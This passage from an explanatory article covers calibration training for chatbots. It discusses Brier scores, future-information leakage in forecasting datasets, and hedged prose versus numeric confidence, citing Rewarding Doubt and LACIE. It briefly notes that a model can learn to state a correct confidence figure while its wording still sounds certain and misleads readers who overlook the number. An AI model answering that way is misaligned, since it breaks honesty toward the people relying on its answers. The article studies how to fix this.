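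Outcomes are also noisy. If the battery is at fault in seven cars out of ten, an answerer who says "definitely the battery" gets a better Brier score on those seven than one who says "70%." The overconfident answerer still has a 15% chance of being ahead overall after ten cars, and about a 3% chance after 30. Training avoids this problem by pooling many questions.

Outcomes take time to arrive, so most researchers train on past events and hide later information from the model. Wrongly dated news articles can still reveal some of that information, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that questions about past events may also appear in a model's original training data. Turtel and colleagues went through their questions only once, in chronological order, because a second pass let the model learn the answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains models on a continuing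 stream of questions about future events, which prevents such leaks but makes the developer wait for each reward.

### From calibrated numbers to calibrated prose

These methods score the confidence number a chatbot states, so it can learn to give the right number without changing its wording. "It's the battery. Confidence: 70%" gets the same score as "It's probably the battery. Confidence: 70%". *Rewarding Doubt* deliberately leaves the wording of the answer unchanged in training. A driver who overlooks the number sees only "It's the battery".

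Converting the number into words afterwards isn't straightforward, because even recent models use hedges that don't reliably match the underlying probabilities. Stating the number itself can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

Developers could instead score the belief a reader forms from the prose. If drivers understand "It's the battery" as 95% and "It's probably the battery" as 65%, the expected Brier scores of their beliefs are about 0.27 and 0.21. Lower is better, so the hedged answer would be rewarded. A 2024 method called LACIE works on a similar principle, using a second language model as the listener. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite an ECE of 0.12 for LACIE on trivia questions, worse than the 0.02 they achieved by training numerical confidence directly. LACIE also teaches a chatbot to suit the listener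 used in training, and real drivers may understand "probably" differently.
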